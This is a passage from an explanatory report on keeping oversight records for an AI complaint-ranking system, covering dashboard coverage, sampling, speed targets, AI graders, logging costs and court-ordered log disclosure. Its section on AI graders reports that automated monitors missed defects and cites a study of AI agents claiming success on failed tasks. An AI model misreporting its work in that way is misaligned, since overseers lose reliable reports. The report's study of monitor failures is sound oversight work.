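Backlogs are easy to miss if the dashboard shows only completed work. Suppose reviewers opened 3,100 of Tuesday's 4,800 complaints after an average wait of two hours. That average would stay at two hours even if nobody ever opened the other 1,700. The dashboard therefore also needs to show the number of complaints still waiting and the age of the oldest one.

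### Why coverage belongs beside every percentage

Suppose a dashboard shows that people reviewed 98% of outputs, but the log behind it contains only 80% of all outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, the log contains 8,000, and people reviewed 7,840 of those. The dashboard doesn't cover the other 2,000, so the true share could be anywhere from 78.4%, if nobody reviewed them, to 98.4%, if people reviewed them all.

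In general, if *c* is the coverage and *r* is the reviewed share of the logged outputs, the true share lies between *c* × *r* and *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*). This range is 1 − *c* wide, so its width depends only on coverage. If staff reviewed the remaining 160 logged outputs, the range would move to 80–100% but stay as wide. The organisation has to find out what happened to the missing outputs to narrow it. On the charger Tuesday, the retailer's coverage was 97.6%, so if the dashboard displayed 98%, the true share would be between 95.6% and 98.0%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

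Entries go missing for many reasons, but a team that uses a tool outside the logging system may well have no review procedure either. If so, the true share is probably near the bottom of the range rather than the middle.

Comparisons between departments can be badly wrong if the dashboard doesn't show coverage. Suppose a second department logs 99% of its outputs and reviews 90% of those. Its true share of reviewed outputs is between 89.1% and 90.1%. The dashboard ranks it below the first department, which shows 98% but may have a true share more than ten points lower. The first department could even raise its percentage by switching off logging for a tool whose outputs nobody reviews.

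The dashboard should show coverage separately for each figure, because some logs are more complete than others. On that Tuesday the retailer logged 97.6% of the model's rankings but only 310 of 325 overrides, or 95.4%. If there is no independent total to compare a figure with, the dashboard should display "coverage unknown". The 2011 bank guidance similarly recommended that reports based on models include indicators of the models' limitations.

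### What a sample can establish

Software can count overrides, but a person has to read a record to judge how good the review was, so figures on review quality usually come from a sample. If a share *p* of all records is faulty and an auditor draws *n* at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 1% and 300 records, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For the same chance, the auditor needs 29 records if the fault rate is 10% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

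The number of records sampled matters much more than the percentage. If three of 300 promotion decisions are faulty, the 10% sample that the EDPS suggests has about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. With the same fault rate, a 10% sample of the retailer's 4,800 daily outputs has about a 99% chance of including at least one faulty output.

If an auditor reads 300 records and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below about 1%, but it may not be zero. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of records. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies this rule to 25 answers that an AI model seemed to have flagged by mistake. People reread them and found no false alarms, but the rate could still be as high as about 12%.

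The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, the chance of finding one among 300 records falls from 95% to about 78%. The sample also cannot include records missing from the log, and it will probably miss very rare dangers. If one complaint in 10,000 concerns a burning device that the model ranked "low", 300 records have about a 3% chance of including one, so the retailer should also search directly for words such as "smoke" and "burn".

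Once auditors have found faults, sorting them by cause often helps more than calculating a rate. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a company's system for checking content quality, which sorts missed cases by cause, such as badly calibrated scores, model errors and unclear policy. The retailer would respond to each of these differently, so a "2% missed" figure alone would not show it what to fix.

### When handling time becomes a target

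Cigna, the insurer behind the 1.2-second denials, also kept a monthly dashboard of its doctors' work. Rucker and Armstrong, reporting for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, examined the dashboards for January and February 2022. Cigna shared the dashboard, a spreadsheet, with more than 70 doctors, who could compare their figures with their colleagues'. Each type of task had a "handle time", such as four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance.

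The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage. Cigna would not explain how it calculated this, but the reporters found a formula that reproduced the percentage for 87% of the doctors. They multiplied the number of cases of each type by its handle time, added up the results and divided by the hours worked. Under this formula, a doctor who decides 1,500 cases with a four-minute handle time in 140 hours gets credit for 100 hours and scores 71%. A doctor who spends eight minutes on each of these cases can't score more than 50%, even if the extra time prevents mistakes, because the formula does not include the quality of the decisions.

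Debby Day worked for Cigna for more than 15 years, reviewing cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. She told the reporters she checked the medical records and caught serious mistakes. One nurse had recommended refusing a scan because the file named the patient's neck, when the injury was to the hip. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a plan that required her to raise her score to at least 70%, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. According to Day, some colleagues kept up by pasting the denial wording that a nurse had prepared, a practice known as "click and close". She also said she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

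Cigna disputed much of this account. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate. It described the handle times as averages, whereas Day had understood them as limits. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, did not tie pay to handle times, and expected thorough reviews. It argued that pressure for speed would not encourage denials, because approving everything would be quicker. But it acknowledged that managers might use the score as "one data point" about a doctor whose figures differed greatly from others', and said it was reassessing the dashboard.

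Whatever Cigna intended, the improvement plan made the score a target for Day. Her account can't show how many other doctors felt the same pressure or whether it led to wrong decisions. The dashboard can't show whether decisions were wrong either, because it measured speed and not accuracy.

A company can also make agreement with software a target. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained performance documents from NaviHealth, a company whose algorithm predicts how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home. In 2022 its case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and in 2023 within 1%. Under the 1% target, ten patients predicted to need 100 days in total could stay no more than 101. NaviHealth said this was one of several measures, that it did not apply the target to individual patients, and that doctors made the decisions to deny care.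 But a case manager who thinks a patient needs another week has a personal reason not to ask for it. A low override rate at such a company would be very weak evidence that the algorithm is accurate.

A high override rate would be an equally bad target, because reviewers could meet it by changing harmless borderline rankings. The retailer should use review times to plan staffing, not to rank people, and consider them alongside the error detection rate. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, which limits the pressure on reviewers, whereas Day's 70% was a minimum. Targets also need regular review. Since 2007, the SSA has expected its judges to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year, a range based partly on input from some regional managers. In *Social Security Disability* (2021), Congress's audit office, the GAO, called for a process to review that expectation.

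### When an AI model does the grading

Reading all of Tuesday's 4,800 outputs at one minute each would take 80 hours. An AI grader, which is a language model that marks other models' outputs against written criteria, can grade all the outputs every day at a small fraction of the cost. A dashboard can then show a quality score for all logged outputs, but the score depends on the grader as well as the outputs.

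MagicSchool AI, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses such graders to supply its dashboards. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The rate fell because a supplier had upgraded the model that did the grading, not because the tools had got worse, and the team lost time finding this out. A dashboard should therefore mark every change of grader on its charts.

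False alarms were a persistent problem. A second AI model re-examined the 140,000 failures from six months of grading and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model may have been wrong about some of these, but false alarms were also common in a check on 2,482 invented test cases, where only 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags were genuine.

This happens easily when real faults are rare. Suppose ten out of 10,000 rankings are dangerously wrong. A grader that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the good rankings will produce about 110 flags, about 100 of them false. Staff who investigate 20 of these flags and find one or two real problems may soon stop checking them.

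Rohlfs and colleagues reduced the false alarms by choosing a suitable model for each criterion, reserving "fail" for clear and serious faults, and often running the same grader several times and raising a flag only if every run failed the output. On the same test cases, the graders then raised 88 flags, of which 43 were genuine, and they caught all 570 severe failures that the team had invented as a check. The improvement may be smaller on new material, because the team adjusted the graders on these cases. The check also covered only severe failures, so it doesn't show how many moderate ones the stricter graders now miss.

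Missed faults are harder to notice than false alarms. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 simulated conversations, the automatic quality check reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI grader noted suspected faults in 125. But its form had no category for mistakes with the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so it filed nearly all of these under "brand voice". Failure reports were based only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the grader's scores. A dashboard connected to that check would have displayed a 0% failure rate. These were deliberately difficult conversations with one company's agent, so the miss rate may be lower elsewhere.

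A simpler tool can also outperform an AI grader. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases where an AI agent reported success but had failed. When each method could flag 10% of cases for human review, the best AI grader found 13% of these failures, and a small text classifier found 72%. That grader used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind today's best models, so the gap may have narrowed.

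Newer graders often agree well with people. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and a human agreed on 91.6% of decisions about whether an answer on geography was acceptable. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found 86.7% agreement between its AI grader and human annotators, compared with 88.9% between pairs of humans. But a grader with high agreement may still be bad at finding rare faults. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a grader that passes everything will agree 99% of the time with a human who grades perfectly.

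### Checking the grader against people

To correct a grader's score, an organisation needs to know how often it passes correct outputs and how often it fails incorrect ones. Staff can estimate both from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that people have also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true share correct = (displayed pass rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

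Here *q*₁ is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, and *q*₀ is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. Suppose the retailer's grader passes 90% of correct rankings and fails 70% of incorrect ones. If the dashboard shows a pass rate of 84%, the corrected figure is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%. If it shows 60%, the corrected figure is 50%, so with the same grader the pass rate understates a good system's accuracy and overstates a poor one's.

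The calibration set limits how accurate the correction can be. If people judged 100 correct and 100 incorrect rankings to obtain these rates, the 95% interval around the corrected 90% would run from about 82% to 100%, even with unlimited AI grades. *The RAT* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its own experiments, in which many unreliable AI labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones. The formula also can't correct a failure rate of zero from a check that misses most faults, because there are no recorded failures to scale up.

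A calibration may not carry over to another model or subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers but only 0.09 when marking another's. When Fiedler used a shared calibration to compare two models, the corrected results could favour the worse model with high statistical confidence. The retailer should therefore recalibrate whenever it changes the grader, the ranking model or the model's instructions.

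The people who label the calibration set should not see the grader's verdicts, or they may simply agree with it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 examples for adjusting the grader without seeing its verdicts, and kept another 108 to test it afterwards. The retailer also has to include outputs that its automatic checks passed. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a researcher read 29 messages that automatic detectors had not flagged and found mistreatment in four of them.

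### Do dashboards replace reading cases?

The case for dashboards is strong, because nobody can read thousands of complaints a day and compare them with last month's from memory. Without counts, the retailer's managers might not learn about the 1,700 unopened complaints until one of the customers who sent them was hurt.

The objection to dashboards is that managers who have one stop reading cases. A reviewed share of 98% looks reassuring, while reading complaints is slow and may only bring bad news. People found the defects in the coffee brand's agent by reading whole conversations, and could not have found them from the 0% figure. AI grading makes it more tempting to skip the reading, because the dashboard then seems to include the results of reading too.

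Better design can answer much of this objection. Every figure should link to the records behind it, so that a manager who sees 14 serious corrections can read all 14. The dashboard should show each figure's definition and coverage beside it, and mark changes to the model, its instructions or the grader on the same timeline. It could also display a few complete cases chosen at random, including some that nobody reviewed and some that the grader passed.

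To get people to follow the links, the retailer could begin its monthly oversight meeting by reading ten of these random cases before anyone looks at the figures. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a fault rate, but a manager who reads a complaint about a smoking charger under the label "low" will probably ask how many more there are, and can use the dashboard to help find out.

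## What does each level cost, and when does moving up pay?

Reading ten random cases a month takes the retailer's managers an hour or two. The platform that supplies those cases costs much the same whether it records a thousand complaints a year or fifty thousand. A folder costs almost nothing to start, but each case takes perhaps a quarter of an hour of somebody's time, so the work grows with the number of cases.

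The fixed costs of keeping oversight records are software, integration with other systems, training and upkeep. The cost per case is the staff time spent writing the record, checking it and finding it later. Time spent on the review itself doesn't belong in the comparison, because someone has to read each case however it is recorded.

The cost of retrieving records is easy to overlook because retrieval is rare. Suppose one case in 100 comes up again, and someone needs three hours to search folders and mailboxes for it. At $32 an hour, the search costs $96, or about $1 for every case on file. On a platform, the search might take ten minutes and add about five cents per case.

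### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. For each level,

yearly cost = fixed cost + cost per case × number of cases

| | Fixed cost a year | Cost per case | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence folder | $0 | $10 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Standard form | $20,000 | $4 | $24,000 | $60,000 | $420,000 |
| Logging platform | $150,000 | $1 | $151,000 | $160,000 | $250,000 |

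The number of cases at which two levels cost the same is the difference in their fixed costs divided by the difference in their costs per case. The form's fixed cost is $20,000 higher than the folder's, but it saves $6 a case, so it is cheaper above about 3,300 cases a year. The platform adds another $130,000 in fixed cost and saves another $3 a case, so it is cheaper than the form above about 43,300 cases a year.

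At 20,000 cases a year, folders would cost $200,000, the platform $170,000 and a form $100,000. A salesperson may compare the platform with folders only and present it as a saving of $30,000, although a form would cost $70,000 less than the platform.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Here only the form's cost per case changes:

| Form's cost per case | Form beats folder above | Platform beats form above |
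|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2,500 cases | 130,000 cases |
| $4 | 3,300 cases | 43,300 cases |
| $6 | 5,000 cases | 26,000 cases |

At $32 an hour, $4 pays for seven and a half minutes of work. If the retailer can halve that time by pre-filling more fields, a platform will need three times the volume to pay for itself. An organisation that finds its forms expensive should try shortening them before it asks for platform quotes.

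The retailer also has to decide what counts as a case. Its reviewers normally override about 300 rankings a day, or 109,500 a year. If each override needs a record, the platform is the cheapest choice at $259,500, against $458,000 for forms. If only changes from "low" to "urgent" need one, the retailer would need about 1,460 records a year, and folders would be enough at $14,600. But that definition saves money by leaving out the cases that matter most, the dangerous complaints that reviewers wrongly left at "low".

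### What official and commercial estimates cover

The best-known official estimate comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the research institute CEPS prepared for the European Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. It estimates that documents and record-keeping for one AI product cost €4,390 a year, made up of about 37 hours of staff time at €32 an hour and 5% of a data officer's salary. Human oversight costs €7,764, most of it for a tenth of a data scientist's time. All five groups of requirements together cost €29,277, about 17% of the value of a typical €170,000 system.

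The retailer can't use these figures to estimate the cost of a log. The record-keeping item covers documenting how a system was built and how it works, providing those documents on request, and protecting confidential information, but not recording individual outputs or interventions. The tenth of a data scientist's time is about 200 hours a year, which the retailer's reviewers would use up in four days if they spent one minute on each of the 3,100 complaints they check daily.

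CEPS made its estimates in late 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), it objected to how a think tank had used them. CEPS said the 17% figure applies only to companies that don't yet meet any of the requirements, and that most already do some of the work. The think tank had also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. According to CEPS, a completely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but only providers need one, and a company that already has such a system pays less.

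Vendors' estimates are much higher. *Total cost estimates*, from the vendor Standard Intelligence, puts first-year compliance at about €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system and €2.88 million for a large one with 25. The first figure is about twelve times the official €29,277. The gap doesn't prove either figure wrong, because the vendor counts start-up work, tools and outside advisers for a whole organisation, but a vendor also benefits if compliance looks like a large project. The vendor's most useful finding is that staffing makes up more than half of the total for every type of organisation, so a retailer that budgets only for a licence will probably run short.

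In November 2025, the EU proposed simpler technical documentation for smaller companies, which it expected to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). That figure also concerns documents about systems, and it is the total for all the companies that would benefit.

Surveys give some idea of what organisations can afford. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, the median privacy budget was $375,000 for the third year running, so the invented platform would take 40% of it. ISACA, a professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its State of Privacy 2026 report. It found that 43% called their budget underfunded and that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. These figures cover only privacy, and some organisations pay for AI governance from another budget, but the same small team often gets the new work.

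IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), written with the vendor Credo AI, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. Treasury & Risk (2025), covering the same report, noted that 49% of participants named a lack of understanding inside their organisation as a challenge. Software won't fix that, so training should be counted as a fixed cost of platforms as well as forms.

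### Storage is cheap and reading is expensive

People often expect storage to be the main cost of logging everything. The size of a record depends on how much it contains. Solozobov describes three evidence tiers and estimates their sizes without having measured them:

| Tier | Size per decision | One million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight: the output, the time and other basic fields | 200–500 bytes | 0.2–0.5 GB |
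| Sampled: also the inputs and a short account of the logic | 2–5 KB | 2–5 GB |
| Full: everything in the schema | 5–20 KB | 5–20 GB |

A million decisions a day, with a 20 KB record for each, produce 20 GB of records a day and 7.3 TB a year. Assuming storage with backups costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month, keeping a rolling year of these records costs $8,760 a year. Records of the retailer's 4,932 complaints a day would fill about 36 GB in a year and cost less than $50 to store. Photos would add to this, since one 3 MB picture of a scorched charger takes as much space as 150 full records.

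Suppose staff read one in every thousand of those million decisions. At two minutes each, the 1,000 decisions take about 33 hours a day, which costs about $389,000 a year at $32 an hour. That is 44 times the cost of storing all the decisions, so a budget that covers only the log leaves out the larger expense.

Solozobov recommends lightweight records for routine decisions, sampled ones for decisions that cross a risk threshold, and full ones for high-stakes or unusual cases. Each record includes its tier, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one. If 90% of the million records were lightweight, 9% sampled and 1% full, each at the upper end of its size range, they would take up 1.1 GB a day instead of 20 GB. That would save only about $8,300 a year in storage.

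Speed is a better reason for using tiers. A million decisions a day is about 12 a second on average. Solozobov estimates that a single program writing a hash chain could handle 25 to 65 lightweight records a second but only 3 to 13 full ones, so it might fall behind even at the average rate if every decision got a full record. These estimates are deliberately cautious, and other tamper-evident designs are much faster. The retailer gets about one complaint every 18 seconds, so either kind of record would be fast enough.

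A serious weakness of risk-based tiers is that software has to choose the tier before anyone knows the decision was wrong. The model ranked the smoking charger "low". If the retailer's software used that ranking to choose the tier, it would keep the least information about the most dangerous mistake of the morning, and it could not recover the prompt later. At the retailer's volume, it makes sense to keep a full record of every ranking, with early deletion dates for personal details.

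### Costs that do not appear on an invoice

A platform gathers sensitive data in one place. Before the retailer had one, somebody who broke into a reviewer's mailbox could read that reviewer's correspondence, but afterwards one stolen administrator's password might expose every customer's address, injury details and photos. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend separate views of the same record for different readers, because a full trace may expose sensitive data while a short summary may omit what somebody needs to challenge a decision. With separate views, the retailer's safety team could see the product and the danger without the customer's address. Building and maintaining those views adds to the fixed cost.

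The resistance that Chappidi and colleagues found suggests that surveillance of reviewers can make the records worse. A reviewer at the retailer who expects managers to search the log for mistakes may write only "fire risk" and leave out "Another of these last month, I think", because that remark is uncertain and could lead managers to ask why nobody acted last month. The retailer can make such omissions less likely by agreeing with its reviewers in writing, before the platform starts, which managers may see individual records and for what purpose. If it later uses the log to rank people anyway, it will have trouble getting candid remarks again.

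A court can also demand the log. The largest dispute of this kind so far began in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT. Other publishers joined, and the plaintiffs wanted to search users' conversations for copied journalism. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but in May she ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). OpenAI fought the order and says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

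The parties next argued over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then resisted producing those in full, but a district judge upheld the order to do so in January 2026, and the company complied. The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

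In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, again with users' identities removed (order quoted on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

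The logs have also let OpenAI support its argument that copying was rare with a count. In an October filing, it said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the filing and notes that the court had not ruled.

Few organisations will face demands on this scale, and in this case the users' conversations were themselves the evidence of the alleged copying. But the law firm Anderson Kill considers the dispute relevant to any organisation that uses AI tools internally, because courts are beginning to decide when such records must be produced. Suppose a customer sues the retailer over a charger fire, and the court orders it to produce 6,000 complaints about chargers. If removing names and addresses takes two minutes per complaint, the work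 will take 200 hours and cost $6,400, not counting legal fees. But the retailer might also need the log to prove that its safety team opened the smoking-charger case within 14 minutes of receiving it.

Keeping records only in a folder doesn't shield the retailer from disclosure, since a court can demand e-mails too. A platform mainly increases the amount of material a court can demand. The deletion dates that the retailer sets for data protection also limit that amount, provided it can suspend them once a dispute is foreseeable.

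The last hidden drawback is dependence on a supplier. The order of May 2025 also covered outputs sent to paying customers through OpenAI's API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Willison reports in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI had previously kept these outputs for 30 days. A retailer that used the API and had promised its customers deletion within 30 days could have been forced to break that promise by a lawsuit it had no part in.

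Changing suppliers is also expensive. The platform's $150,000 a year might consist of $60,000 for the licence, $50,000 for upkeep, $10,000 for training and $30,000 for integration work, which cost $90,000 in total and is spread over three years. If the supplier closes after one year, the whole $90,000 counts towards that year, raising its fixed cost to $210,000. The platform would then have needed about 63,300 cases, instead of 43,300, to become cheaper than the form. Before signing, the retailer should export one complete case to an ordinary file and check that somebody without access to the platform can follow it.

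### When to move up for reasons other than volume

Severe consequences can justify a better record even when there are few cases, though that often means a more careful form or folder rather than the platform. At 2,000 cases a year, the form costs $8,000 a year more than the folder. If a missing record would cost the retailer $100,000 in a dispute, the form pays for itself by preventing at least one such loss every 12 years. The platform costs $124,000 a year more than the form at this volume, so it wouldn't pay for itself even if it prevented one such loss every year.

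Speed is a stronger argument for a platform. If an AI agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund within ten seconds, nobody can fill in a form between the steps. But logging a refund quickly doesn't prevent a wrong one. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what an agent did, but only six clearly described where somebody could intervene, and two how to undo an action. These numbers don't show how common such controls are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail and companies may have controls they don't publish. They are still a reason for a buyer to ask whether staff can interrupt the agent and undo its actions.

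Shi and DiFranzo also warn that constant requests for approval tire people and lead them to consent without much thought. They would place checks before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the user. The retailer could let the agent refund $15 by itself but require a person's approval before it refunds $500 or closes a complaint that mentions fire.

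A legal duty can override the calculation. From December 2027, the retailer's promotion system must have automatic logs, however few employees it assesses. At 300 decisions a year, the hypothetical platform would cost $501 per decision. The retailer shouldn't need to pay that, because the provider has to build logging into the product. The retailer's own costs are mainly storage and a short form for the managers' reasons.

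Failed single-case tests are the most practical reason to change, provided that somebody first finds out why they failed. The next level up is often not the cheapest repair:

| Why the test failed | Cheapest likely repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody filed the model version | The system's owner adds a dated note to the folder after every change |
| Reviewers left out different facts | A standard form |
| The model's output disappeared after the override | A form that copies the output when the reviewer opens the case |
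| Unopened complaints left no record | Automatic entries for every ranking |
| Events in several programs could not be matched | A platform that uses one case number throughout |
| The reviewer's reason was empty or untrue | Fewer cases per reviewer and spot checks |

A platform would do little to fix the last of these failures, and it can fix the first only if the model's supplier provides a version number.

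### Running old and new records side by side

An organisation that expects to need a platform eventually should usually start with a form. A few months of forms show which fields reviewers fill in and which ones investigators use, and changing a form costs much less than changing software connected to five other systems. This doesn't apply if the AI system acts too fast for forms or the law requires automatic logs.

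The retailer should move one queue at a time and keep both records for about a month, preferably a month when the model's instructions change. At 60,000 cases a year, a month of duplicate forms costs $20,000. If reviewers fill in the old form for only a random tenth of the cases, the duplicates cost $2,000 and still provide 500 cases to compare.

Each week somebody should look for cases that appear in only one record or where the two disagree. An override that appears only on a form points to a gap in the logging, while a log entry without a form may mean that the reviewer skipped the paperwork. The retailer also has to put in writing which record is official during the overlap, so that nobody can later choose the more convenient version when the two disagree.

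The retailer should run the single-case test on the new record alone before it drops the forms. If staff can reconstruct 60 randomly chosen cases without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 5%. The sample should include overrides, approvals and complaints that nobody opened. The retailer should keep blank forms available afterwards for reviewers to use when the platform is down.

Old folders should stay as they are, in a read-only archive, until their deletion dates. Copying them into the platform is risky because an old note would get a new entry date, and a reader might think it was written then. A list that links old case numbers to file locations is cheaper and doesn't alter the evidence.

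### What people should still write themselves

Even with a platform, the retailer should have reviewers explain overrides in their own words and not let a model draft the explanations. If reviewers override 65 rankings in 1,000 and spend three minutes explaining each override, the explanations take a little over three hours and add only about ten cents to the average case.

The manager who approves new instructions should also write down any objections colleagues raised. Software won't log, for example, a warning from someone in customer service that refund requests sometimes mention injuries. Corridor conversations and unrecorded phone calls also need a dated note, because no program captures them.

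After a near miss like the one with the charger, each person involved should write a short account within a day or two, before they compare memories. The reviewer could use theirs to explain which earlier charger came to mind, and the safety team could then look for that charger's customer.
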